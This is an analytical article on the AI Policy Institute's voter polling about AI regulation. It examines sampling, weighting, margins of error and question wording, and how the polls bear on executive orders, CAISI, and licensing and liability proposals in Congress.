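# Daniel Colson and the AI Policy Institute's Polling on Federal AI Law and Executive Action

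## Daniel Colson, the AI Policy Institute and how its polls are made

Daniel Colson is the founder and executive director of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an organisation that has polled American voters about artificial intelligence since July 2023. AIPI asks them whether the federal government should test or approve the most capable AI models before companies release them, who should be responsible for harm a model causes, and how much AI will matter in elections. Colson and his colleagues present the results to members of Congress and the press as evidence that voters want AI regulated.

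Before working on AI policy, Colson co-founded Reserve, which offers financial services in countries with high inflation, and CampusPA, a personal-assistant company. His biography in AIPI's August 2023 launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, also describes him as a researcher in sociology, military theory and catastrophic risk.

AIPI said in that release that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it would fill the gap and "pressure lawmakers to take action". Its core mission was to demonstrate that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation. Most pollsters would reach such a conclusion only after polling. AIPI's June 2026 report, *The AI Safety Majority*, instead describes its work as independent research and polling. A separate non-profit, the AI Policy Network, does the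 lobbying, and AIPI's website lists it as another organisation that Colson founded and runs.

AIPI's aim seems to have changed less than its language. On a fundraising page for its 2026 budget, AIPI gives its mission as "to channel public concern into effective governance" and defines success as a large increase in congressional and public awareness of human-level and superhuman AI. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, labels AIPI "a pro-caution advocacy organization". That label still looks fair. AIPI's advocacy doesn't make its numbers wrong, but it is a good reason to read the poll questions before the results.

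On the same fundraising page, AIPI reported receiving about $2.3 million over twelve months. It listed grants of $200,000 and $1.435 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropy that works to reduce global catastrophic risks, and also mentioned individual donors. The two grants add up to the $1,635,000 that Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Policy Institute* copies from the fund's 2025 records, with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the source of the money. AIPI spent $1.12 million in 2025 and set a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026, with about a quarter for polling, research and events combined.

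### From YouGov to its own surveys

AIPI hired YouGov, a commercial pollster that interviews people online, for its first surveys. YouGov's *Panel methodology* explains that anyone can join its panel but that the company decides whom to invite to each survey. YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters for AIPI on July 18–21, 2023, and weighted the answers by gender, age, race, education and region, according to EMARKETER's *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023). YouGov ran a second poll for AIPI that September.

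AIPI later began to run its own surveys, using web panels from other companies. It has documented its June 2026 survey most fully. AIPI's own staff wrote and reviewed the questions. Cint, which also owns the Lucid survey marketplace, supplied respondents from opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take online surveys, usually for a small reward. Over two days, 1,007 likely voters completed the questionnaire. Some questions were attention checks to catch people who click without reading. AIPI kept the respondents who failed them but gave their answers less weight. It then weighted the whole sample to population targets for gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. It published the toplines (the whole sample's answers to each question) and the crosstabs (the same answers split by party, age and so on).

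Weighting considerably changed the sample's racial and ethnic makeup. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) show 55 Hispanic and 185 Black respondents. In the weighted *AI Toplines* (2026), each group makes up 11% of the sample, or about 111 people. The average weight was therefore about 2 for Hispanic respondents and 0.6 for Black respondents.

AIPI's June 2026 report supports the use of panels cheaper than YouGov's by saying that in 2023 AIPI commissioned YouGov to repeat a set of its questions with identical wording and the same target population, and that the results "tracked closely across items". The report gives no figures, link or footnote there and does not identify the survey that YouGov repeated, so readers cannot check the claim from the report. Even a perfect match would not rule out bias, because YouGov also draws on what the methods note to *Policy Support* (2026) calls an "opt-in panel",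 and two such panels can be biased in the same direction.

One AIPI survey allows a rough public check of the validation claim. AIPI surveyed 1,053 people over web panels on May 3 and released the toplines as *AIPI Survey*. The document gives no year, but AIPI's first poll was in July 2023, and weighting the survey to the 2020 election results would have been an odd choice after November 2024, which leaves May 2024. Three of its statements also appear in the YouGov poll of July 2023. Agreement with "I feel afraid of artificial intelligence" was 55% with YouGov and 53% on the web panels. Distrust of technology executives' self-regulation was 82% with YouGov and 73% on the panels, and agreement that it would be good to stop or significantly slow AI progress was 62% and 50%, respectively. Opinion can move in nine months, so the gaps do not refute the validation claim, but they are wide enough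 that AIPI ought to publish the data behind it.

### What the margin of error leaves out

AIPI reports a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points for June 2026. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin on a result near one half is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n)

With n = 1,007, this gives a margin of 3.1 points. Solving for n with a margin of 4.2 points gives n ≈ 545. This is the effective sample size, meaning that AIPI's 1,007 weighted interviews give about as much information as 545 interviews with people drawn at random. The loss presumably comes from the weights, since estimates vary more from sample to sample when some people count three times as much as others.

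| Survey | Respondents | Random-sample margin | Reported margin | Implied effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (YouGov) | 1,001 | ±3.1 | ±3.3 | about 880 |
| September 2023 (YouGov) | 1,118 | ±2.9 | ±3.2 | about 940 |
| May 3, 2024 (web panels) | 1,053 | ±3.0 | ±4.9 | about 400 |
| June 2026 (web panels) | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | about 545 |

The September figures come from AIPI's *Poll shows voters oppose open sourcing AI models* (2023). By this measure, AIPI lost about half of its precision per interview when it moved away from YouGov, if the two pollsters calculate their margins in comparable ways. The June 2026 loss is not unusual, though. Dividing 1,007 by 545 gives a design effect (the factor by which weighting shrinks a sample) of about 1.85. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults from a randomly recruited panel,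 has a design effect of 1.68.

The larger worry is that neither margin of error, 3.1 or 4.2 points, accounts for how people enter the sample. The formula assumes that chance decides, but people choose to join an opt-in panel, and nobody knows how likely any given voter was to end up there. Weighting can correct for a shortage of, say, voters without a degree, but not for a difference in outlook between people who take online surveys for rewards and people of the same age, education and vote who don't. If the survey takers are more at ease with technology, or more anxious about it, the sample of 1,007 is skewed, and adding ten thousand more interviews from the same kind of panel wouldn't correct it.

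Some panel members also answer without trying. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested this for the Pew Research Center on 11,114 respondents from the Lucid marketplace. He asked four trap questions whose true answer is almost always no, such as whether the respondent had visited the International Space Station. Ten per cent said they had, and 18% said yes to at least one trap question. Such respondents tend to say yes to whatever a survey asks. Before any screening, 7% of the sample answered yes to ten or more of fifteen yes/no questions. They also favour the first answer listed. Across thirteen questions, putting an answer at the top of the list raised its share by 7 points on average, and by 3 points after Mercer removed everyone who had said yes to a trap question.

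AIPI's down-weighting should help, but probably only in part, since Mercer notes that many attention checks miss most bogus respondents and catch some honest ones. He also found that bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. The June 2026 survey counted the answers of its 55 Hispanic respondents double, including those of any fakes the checks didn't catch. Bogus answers can shift a result by several points, which is too little to produce a majority of 84% to 7% but enough to make party or age subgroup results unreliable to the nearest point.

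### The launch poll: 72% or 82%?

One result from the poll that introduced AIPI has been reported inconsistently. In its August 2023 release, AIPI reported that 72% of voters preferred slowing down AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. The Hill repeated the 72% in *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. The Washington Examiner gave the figures as 82% and 8% in *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development*, as does AIPI's own homepage.

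YouGov had asked two questions, and AI Impacts lists the results of each. After reading brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose speeding up. On the other question, 72% chose "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" and 12% chose developing it more quickly. The release combined the 72% from the second question with the 8% from the first. AIPI's homepage correctly pairs 82% with 8%, but describes them as a preference for "slowing down", which is the other question's wording. A voter who thinks that AI companies already proceed carefully could choose to "go slowly and deliberately" without wanting anything to slow down. The right figure for slowing is 72% to 12%. The mismatched 72% and 8% also appear in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, an article on the Sentience Institute's polling.

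Two other questions in the same poll of 1,001 voters asked about stronger measures, and support fell as the measures got stricter. Of these voters, 62% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research, with 25% opposed. A headline could give any of the four numbers as the share of voters who want AI slowed.

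AIPI gave the share who believe that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event as 83% in its summary line and 86% in the list of findings below it. The item results in AI Impacts' list add up to 86%, but only if the 33% who called such an event "somewhat likely" are counted along with the 25% who said "very" and the 28% who said "extremely". AIPI's homepage still has 83%.

One statement in the AIPI poll can also be compared directly with YouGov's own polling. In June 2023, YouGov asked 2,000 people whether they agreed that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 55% did. Seven weeks later, 70% agreed with the same statement in the AIPI poll. AIPI polled voters, and earlier questions may have primed them. Either could explain part of the 15-point gap.

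### Slower, but how much slower?

The survey of May 3, 2024 is the clearest example of how the form of a question can affect the answers. AIPI asked whether progress in AI should be going faster or slower, without offering "about the same" or "not sure", and 83% chose slower against 17% for faster. Earlier in the questionnaire, half of the same respondents had agreed that stopping or significantly slowing AI would be good, while 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure. So at least a third of the sample chose "slower" without agreeing with the stronger statement. Among independents, 80% chose slower, but more disagreed with the stronger statement (43%) than agreed with it (35%).

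People can hold both views without contradiction, since "slower" may mean a little slower. But the 83% also includes people who had no particular view and had to choose an answer. When pollsters offered a middle answer in 2023, many people took it. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reports that the polling firm Public First found 33% for slowing AI, 39% for continuing at around the same pace and 11% for accelerating. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 49% thought the pace too fast, 30% thought it fine and 2.5% thought it too slow. In all of these polls, people who want AI slower outnumber people who want it faster by at least three to one, though whether they form a majority depends on the answers offered.

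Colson has interpreted his polls as showing that voters want a third way between halting AI development and giving industry free rein. "Stopping AI development is not seen as an option," he told TIME in mid-2024. A later CBS News poll supports him. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, September 2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. CBS News, which does not campaign for regulation, found opinion leaning the same way as in AIPI's 2023 poll, with the same distinction between slowing and stopping that divided AIPI's respondents in May 2024.

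### The item on losing control

AIPI states in the methodology of its June 2026 report that it wrote the questions with "neutral ordering, balanced framing, and no advocacy-push items". Much of the questionnaire fits this description. For example, the questions on federal testing and review set out what supporters and critics say before asking for a view. Question 18 in the toplines does not fit. In it, AIPI tells respondents that the growing power of AI brings "a serious risk of losing control" and that Congress should make sure the danger is dealt with, then asks whether they agree. Of the respondents, 84% agreed and 7% disagreed.

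The item presents its premise as fact and then asks for one answer to two claims. People who doubt the risk but see no harm in Congress looking into it will probably agree, while those who take the risk seriously but want Congress to stay out of it have no good answer. The item includes no opposing argument, and the 84% counts anyone who says yes to everything. AIPI doesn't define "advocacy-push", but on any ordinary reading the term covers an item that asserts the advocate's main claim before asking for support.

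It is harder to tell how much the asserted premise added. Two neighbouring items drew about as much agreement without asserting a risk outright. In one, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, and in the other, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. Neither included a counterargument. Questions in the same survey that gave both sides drew 59% support for government safety testing and 55% for shared international standards. The proposals differ, and an off switch may simply be easier to support, but the agree/disagree format probably explains a good part of the gap. AIPI could find out how much by giving half of its next sample the off-switch question with an objection attached.

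## Polls on Biden's executive order and on later presidential action

AIPI's launch poll had mostly asked about AI in general. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which gave pollsters a specific federal measure to ask about. The order was about 20,000 words long and addressed mainly to government departments.

The order's requirements for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, fill about one page. In section 4.2, Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to make these companies report to the federal government under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. They had to disclose their current and planned training runs and the security around them. They also had to report who held each model's weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its output), how they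 protected those weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the rule applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report it.

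The order did not require companies to pass a test or wait for permission before releasing a model. Under section 4.2, a developer could report alarming red-team results and release the model the next day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On the Executive Order* that the order "mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government". In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, he noted that it included neither licensing nor liability, and quoted a commentator who pointed out that no company had yet trained a model above the order's reporting threshold.

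### What 69% of voters supported

Soon after the signing, AIPI surveyed 1,132 registered voters through the Lucid marketplace and weighted the sample to match the electorate it projected for 2024. In the headline of its 2023 release, AIPI wrote that a "vast majority" of voters in every political camp supported the order. Overall, 69% supported it and 15% opposed it. AIPI reported support of 64% among Republicans and 65% among independents but gave no figure for Democrats. If the three groups were equal in size, support among Democrats would have been about 78%.

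The Republican figure is much less exact than the overall one. AIPI reported a margin of error of 3.8 points for the whole sample, and the margin for a group one third that size is larger by a factor of √3. If Republicans made up a third of the sample, their margin was therefore

3.8 × √3 ≈ 6.6 points

That puts Republican support between 57% and 71%, which is a majority across the range but not a "vast" one at 57%.

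The answers to the other questions were similar. Of these voters, 75% thought the government should do more to regulate AI, 18% thought it had done enough and 6% thought it had done too much. When asked about priorities, 71% favored restricting potentially dangerous capabilities and 15% favored expanding access and lowering prices. On the testing and monitoring of large training runs, 71% wanted stronger requirements, while 10% thought such requirements restricted companies unduly. AIPI also asked whether companies without federal funding should have to buy biological materials from suppliers that screen orders, and 61% agreed, with 12% against. Biden had made such screening a condition of federal research money, so this question was about extending the order. The answers on doing more and on stronger testing also measure support for going further, and someone who thought the order too weak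 could have given all of these answers.

AIPI's release did not quote the question behind the 69%, or say whether it named Biden or whether respondents first read a description of the order. The questionnaire presumably described parts of the order somewhere, since AIPI says which provisions were the most popular. If those descriptions came before the main question, the 69% reflects opinions of AIPI's summary. That summary was generous in at least one place. AIPI credits the order with provisions that "prevent companies from training powerful AI models without Americans' knowledge", but section 4.2 required companies to inform the federal government and did not require anyone to tell the public. If the descriptions came later, or not at all, most respondents were judging a very long document from a few days of headlines, or from the name of the president who signed it.

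### One provision at a time

In November 2023, the polling firm Ipsos avoided part of this problem by asking about the order's provisions separately, so respondents could say whether they wanted standards for testing AI without having read the order. *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI* reported that more than 70% of Democrats and of Republicans supported developing such standards. Equally large shares backed best practices for detecting AI-made content, guidance against discrimination in housing and federal programs, and work with other nations on responsible AI. The parties split on more federal money for AI research, which 60% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported.

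These results are better evidence of public opinion on the order's contents than the 69% figure is, but they don't cover the part that bound frontier developers. All four of the popular provisions give work to government agencies, and Ipsos reported no result on whether companies should have to tell the government about their training runs.

People may also like a provision only until they hear the arguments against it. Researchers at the University of Maryland tested this by giving respondents arguments for and against each proposal. In their first survey, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), large majorities in both parties endorsed seven proposals then before Congress and the executive branch. In a later survey, CISSM, the university's centre for security studies, asked about requiring companies to disclose, on request, how they had trained AI that makes decisions. A majority found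 the argument about government overreach convincing, but 77% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats still supported the rule. These systems differ from the frontier models of section 4.2, but the duty to disclose is similar. Biden's reporting rule would probably have done well in such a test, which is a firmer basis for calling it popular than anything in AIPI's release.

### From support to repeal

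By the summer of 2024 Donald Trump was running for president on a promise to repeal the order. AIPI polled nearly 1,000 people that July and gave the results to Politico, which reported in *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) that 43% of Republicans favoured repeal, 20 points more than among Democrats. Robertson thought 43% was low for a promise by the party's own candidate. He did not give the share of Republicans who opposed repeal, so it is unclear whether supporters outnumbered opponents.

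The 43% looks rather high compared with the 2023 poll, in which 36% of Republicans did not support the order. That 36% includes the undecided, so outright opposition must have been lower. Sampling error and the change of question could explain some of the difference, but Republican opposition had probably grown. The journalist Matthew Yglesias had expected this. Mowshowitz quotes him in November 2023 advising against much coverage of the administration's AI safety work, because he thought a high profile would lead Republicans to oppose it.

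In the same poll, the party gap over Biden's order nearly disappeared on the question of regulation in general. Robertson reports that 31% of Trump voters and 30% of Biden voters wanted the strictest possible rules in a second Trump term, and only 3% and 5%, respectively, wanted to remove all regulations. A middle option, removing barriers while adding rules to make AI safe, drew 44% of Trump voters and 35% of Biden voters. A Republican could choose it and still want Biden's order revoked. Many Republicans seem to have objected to Biden's order, or to Biden himself, more than to regulating AI.

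Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. AIPI surveyed 1,228 people from January 19 to 21, but its *AIPI Toplines* contain no question on the repeal.

### The AI Safety Institute and its successor

In that survey, AIPI also asked about the US AI Safety Institute, an office set up under Biden to evaluate AI models and write voluntary standards for their developers. No statute established the institute, so a new president could close it. AIPI described its mission favourably and gave no argument against it. Among respondents, 56% supported establishing the institute in law, 12% were opposed and 32% were not sure.

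The next question concerned a bill that would do the same and also create testing facilities at government labs, prize competitions, research datasets and international work on standards. Support fell to 47%, with 16% opposed, though none of the additions sounds controversial. AIPI had left the mission statement out of this question, which may explain part of the drop. Some voters may also have disliked the spending, as many Republicans did in the Ipsos poll. Since support for one provision did not fully carry over to a package that contained it, support for a package may also be a poor guide to support for its individual provisions.

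The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI continued to test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, a practice that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces to the Biden administration. In June 2026 AIPI asked again about giving CAISI a basis in law, this time including an opposing argument about bureaucracy and government influence. Support was 64%, with 17% opposed. Republican support had risen from 48% to 66%, far more than sampling error would explain, while Democratic support had risen only from 63% to 67%.

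### The White House review of 2026

On May 7, 2026, while the White House was drafting an order on the review of new AI models, YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank. Mitchell (2026), in *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order*, reported that 82% wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety, 4% did not, and 14% were neutral. The headline repeats the weak step in AIPI's 2023 release by treating support for vetting as support for a particular order. That step is harder to justify here because officials had not settled the text, so respondents can't have been endorsing it. The New York Times had reported mandatory vetting for all frontier models, but Mitchell's own sources told her that it would apply to companies seeking government contracts, and might be optional even for them.

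Mitchell reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) that Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology figures. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their hacking ability. The order does not name CAISI, and it states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

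Accounts differ on how much Trump changed the order before signing it. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) says the shelved version had "stricter requirements" and credits Sacks with securing the voluntary framework and the 30-day limit. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two texts nearly identical. The most specific comparison, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable differences: a cut in the period of access from 90 days to 30, and a consulting role for the Secretary of Commerce. BGR does not list a switch from mandatory to voluntary review, so the May draft was probably voluntary too, and the mandatory version had been dropped earlier.

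AIPI began polling on June 10, eight days after the signing, and told respondents that White House officials "are considering" an order to create a more formal safety review. Given arguments from both sides, 65% supported such a review and 19% opposed it. The question left out that Trump had just signed a voluntary version, though its premise wasn't quite false, since Axios had reported that the White House was still weighing further rules. The opponents' argument about red tape and government control may help explain why support was 17 points lower than in the YouGov poll, though Mitchell does not quote that poll's wording. When AIPI asked which kind of review people preferred, 65% chose a required one and 22% chose a voluntary one, like the one Trump had signed.

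An official told CBS News in August that the administration had finished the framework (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House had still not published it on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Whose policy it is, and what support protects

Each party's support seems to depend on which president backs a measure. The first Democratic figure below is the estimate based on equal party shares. The May 2026 row gives figures for Trump and Harris voters.

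| Poll | Measure | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 2023 | Biden's order | 64% | about 78% |
| AIPI, January 2025 | AI Safety Institute in law | 48% | 63% |
| Institute for Family Studies, May 2026 | White House vetting | 90% | 79% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Government safety testing | 65% | 56% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Formal review before release | 66% | 64% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | CAISI in law | 66% | 67% |

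Republican support was about 15 points below Democratic support when the measures were Biden's, and equal or higher when they were Trump's. The institute's name had also lost the word "safety", and by 2026 models such as Anthropic's Mythos had become good at finding software vulnerabilities, which may worry Republicans more than the risks people discussed in 2023. But to explain the shift, these changes would have to have raised Republican support while barely affecting Democrats. The simpler explanation is that some respondents in each party based their answers on who was president.

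Trump revoked Biden's order despite its public support. A president can undo a predecessor's order with a signature, and will hesitate only if he expects it to hurt him politically. AIPI conceded in *Poll: Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US* (December 2023) that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". Most of the order's supporters were unlikely to change their vote over it, and a large minority of Republicans wanted it revoked.

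Party loyalty can't explain the events of 2026, because 90% of Trump voters in the Institute for Family Studies poll favoured vetting by Trump's own White House and 3% opposed it. One week after Mitchell published that figure, Trump called off the signing, and the order he signed in June made participation voluntary for the companies.

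## Polls on federal approval of AI models and on company liability

Trump's June 2026 order left government review voluntary, and a compulsory review that outlasts one administration would need an act of Congress. Members of Congress have considered two main ways to bind frontier developers. One is federal approval, a form of licensing in which a company may release a model only after a government body has certified it. The other is a liability rule, which lets the company decide when to release a model but makes it legally responsible for harm done with it.

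### What Congress has considered

On September 8, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for a law that would include both federal approval of AI models and company liability. An independent oversight body would run a licensing regime, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Companies would need a licence to develop advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, as the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* explains. People harmed by AI could also sue the company themselves, according to *Oversight of AI* by the law firm Crowell.

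The two senators' later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is narrower. Introduced in September 2025, it would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over details of a model's training and architecture. They could not deploy the model without complying, and the bill sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation. Requiring developers to cooperate with the evaluators is a weaker condition than requiring a licence that the evaluators could refuse.

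Several more proposals followed in 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, senators were negotiating a draft that came closer to federal approval of AI models. It would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

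Congress was slow to act on any of them. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill that month, but the Speaker had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By the end of September the Senate talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

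### A ban, no regulation or safety mandates

In its main test of opinion on such laws, AIPI has voters compare each of three policies with the other two. In the January 2025 version, one policy was a ban on building AI systems larger than existing ones until research had proved them safe. Another was no regulation, under which users would be responsible for illegal activity and developers would face no new rules. The third, safety mandates, included federal approval. Developers would have to take safety and security measures, and could release a model only once "a government oversight board certifies" that they had accounted for extreme risks.

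AIPI repeated the test in June 2026. Each cell below gives the share for the policy named first, then the share for its rival.

| Pairing | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandates or "guardrails" against no regulation | 73% to 7% | 78% to 8% |
| Mandates or "guardrails" against a ban | 58% to 20% | 66% to 21% |
| A ban against no regulation | 48% to 18% | 63% to 17% |

In AIPI's June 2026 toplines, the option that 78% chose is called "regulatory guardrails". It would require developers to build protections against extreme risks into their models, but AIPI had taken out the licensing, so no board would certify anything. The 78% does not measure support for licensing, because a voter who thinks government approval would cripple the industry could still choose this option.

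Support for mandates rose from 73% to 78% because the "not sure" share fell from 20% to 14%. Among respondents who picked a side, 91% preferred mandates to no regulation in both surveys (73 out of 80, then 78 out of 86). Removing the oversight board seems to have made little difference, at least when the only alternative was no regulation.

AIPI changed the wording of the ban much less, and support for it over no regulation rose by 15 points. Much of that rise also came from undecided voters, though support among voters with an opinion still grew from 73% to 79%. Few people seem to want a ban for its own sake, since only 21% chose it when guardrails were also an option. AIPI itself thinks the 63% who chose a ban over no regulation were rejecting the lack of regulation more than calling for prohibition.

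An earlier result is harder to interpret. In June 2024 AIPI surveyed 1,481 voters on "four high level approaches". Its release, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, reports 80% support for mandates with board certification and 24% for letting companies regulate themselves. These add up to 104%, so they can't be two answers to one single-choice question or the result of a head-to-head comparison, although AIPI wrote that the question "forced voters to choose". AIPI may have asked about the approaches in pairs, as it did in January 2025. The 80% would then come from one pair and the 24% from another, perhaps self-regulation against a pause. The January 2025 results fit this explanation, since no regulation drew 18% against a ban but only 7% against mandates. Respondents may instead have rated each approach separately.

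That poll is also less precise than its size suggests. AIPI reported a margin of error of 5 points, which implies an effective sample of about 385 people. The fall from 80% in 2024 to 73% in 2025 may be due more to the change in format than to a shift in opinion.

### Review before release

Other questions in AIPI's June 2026 survey are closer to what Congress was debating. Voters preferred required over voluntary review by 65% to 22%, which is not support for licensing. Companies would have to submit their models, but AIPI did not say what would happen to a model that did badly. Support was weaker among voters aged 18 to 34, 50% of whom preferred required review, according to AIPI.

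It matters whether a poll offers both a voluntary and a compulsory option, because most people will apparently support a voluntary measure when asked about it alone, even if they would prefer a compulsory one. By early December 2026, according to its list of releases, AIPI was reporting that three in four likely voters supported the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge by Trump and six AI companies.

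The best evidence on approval in the June survey is a question that compared AI review with the review of new drugs. A formal process before wide release was the choice of 68% of respondents, while 20% chose light-touch oversight, in which companies mostly test their own models and the government steps in after problems occur. Among Democrats, 76% chose the formal process, compared with 64% of Republicans. Regulators can refuse to approve a drug, so the comparison suggests that they could also refuse to approve an AI model, but respondents had to infer this.

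AIPI also described a bill requiring companies to conduct safety tests before releasing their most powerful systems, which 71% supported and 13% opposed. Support was 72% among both Democrats and Republicans. The overall support of 71% is the highest of the three figures, though this rule is the weakest, because the companies would do the testing and no official would have to approve the result. The three figures show a solid majority for some compulsory step before release, but they differ too little, and the question formats vary too much, to show that support falls as the rule gets stricter.

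### Questions that come with objections

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked about approval more directly in the same 2025 survey that produced the figures on disclosure of training data. Respondents considered a proposal under which certain AI programs had to pass tests run by the government or an independent third party. A program that failed would not be "approved for general use", according to the questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The sample of 1,202 adults was no better than AIPI's, since it also came from opt-in panels, including Cint's, but the questionnaire was better. Respondents read a briefing and rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, and experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the text.

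Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each opposing argument convincing. The argument that convinced the most people was that federal officials could write their own political bias into the tests. Even so, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it, the Program for Public Consultation reported in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Support had been 81% in its 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters (Program for Public Consultation, 2024). On a scale from 0 to 10, 70% rated the proposal above the midpoint, labelled "just tolerable", so at least 9% of respondents favoured a rule that they found tolerable at best.

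Unlike AIPI's questions, the Maryland proposal concerns AI that decides who gets a loan, a job or medical cover, and its tests look for illegal conduct, bias and poor data security. Someone could want such tests without wanting the government to certify a general-purpose model against misuse for bioweapons. The briefing also compared the tests with drug approval, which probably raised support. Still, the Maryland result is stronger evidence than anything from AIPI that most people accept in principle that a government may refuse to let an AI product onto the market, because respondents accepted this after reading the arguments against it.

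Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, after public warnings about rogue AI agents, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. The word "independent" does not specify who would write the standards or whether anyone would check a model before its release. On a separate question with four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated. In June, when AIPI asked people to choose between a similar ban and guardrails, 21% chose the ban.

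### The case against approval

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, made the opposing case to a House subcommittee in September 2025. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), he contrasts Europe's "regulate-first" approach with America's "try-first" one. He argues that rules imposed before any harm has occurred treat developers as guilty until proven innocent, and that the paperwork burdens small companies most because large ones can afford to comply. He attributes American leadership in computing to Congress's decision in the 1990s not to regulate the internet like a public utility, and he notes that existing consumer-protection and discrimination laws apply when someone uses AI to do harm.

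Thierer has also objected to licensing in particular. He said that catching unlicensed developers would require "Orwellian" levels of surveillance, and he doubted that China would follow the same rules, according to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*. The objections about surveillance and small companies are weaker if a rule covers only models that a handful of firms can afford to train. They become stronger as training gets cheaper, unless the government keeps raising the threshold.

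Thierer would let CAISI oversee the safety of frontier models, with more authority and money from Congress, and he is open to federal transparency requirements and "tailored liability rules". AIPI's "no regulation" option does not represent this view, so the 20% who chose light-touch oversight are probably a better estimate of how many people agree with him than the 8% who chose no regulation in June 2026.

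AIPI is fairer to opponents in its questions on testing and review, which mention red tape, slower innovation and government control. Thierer does raise these objections, but AIPI gives them only one sentence and omits his points about small companies and existing law. The three-way test includes no objections. AIPI wrote in its June 2026 report that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", but the published wording only describes each policy. It offers rival options without arguing against guardrails, so a respondent could choose guardrails without reading about any possible drawbacks.

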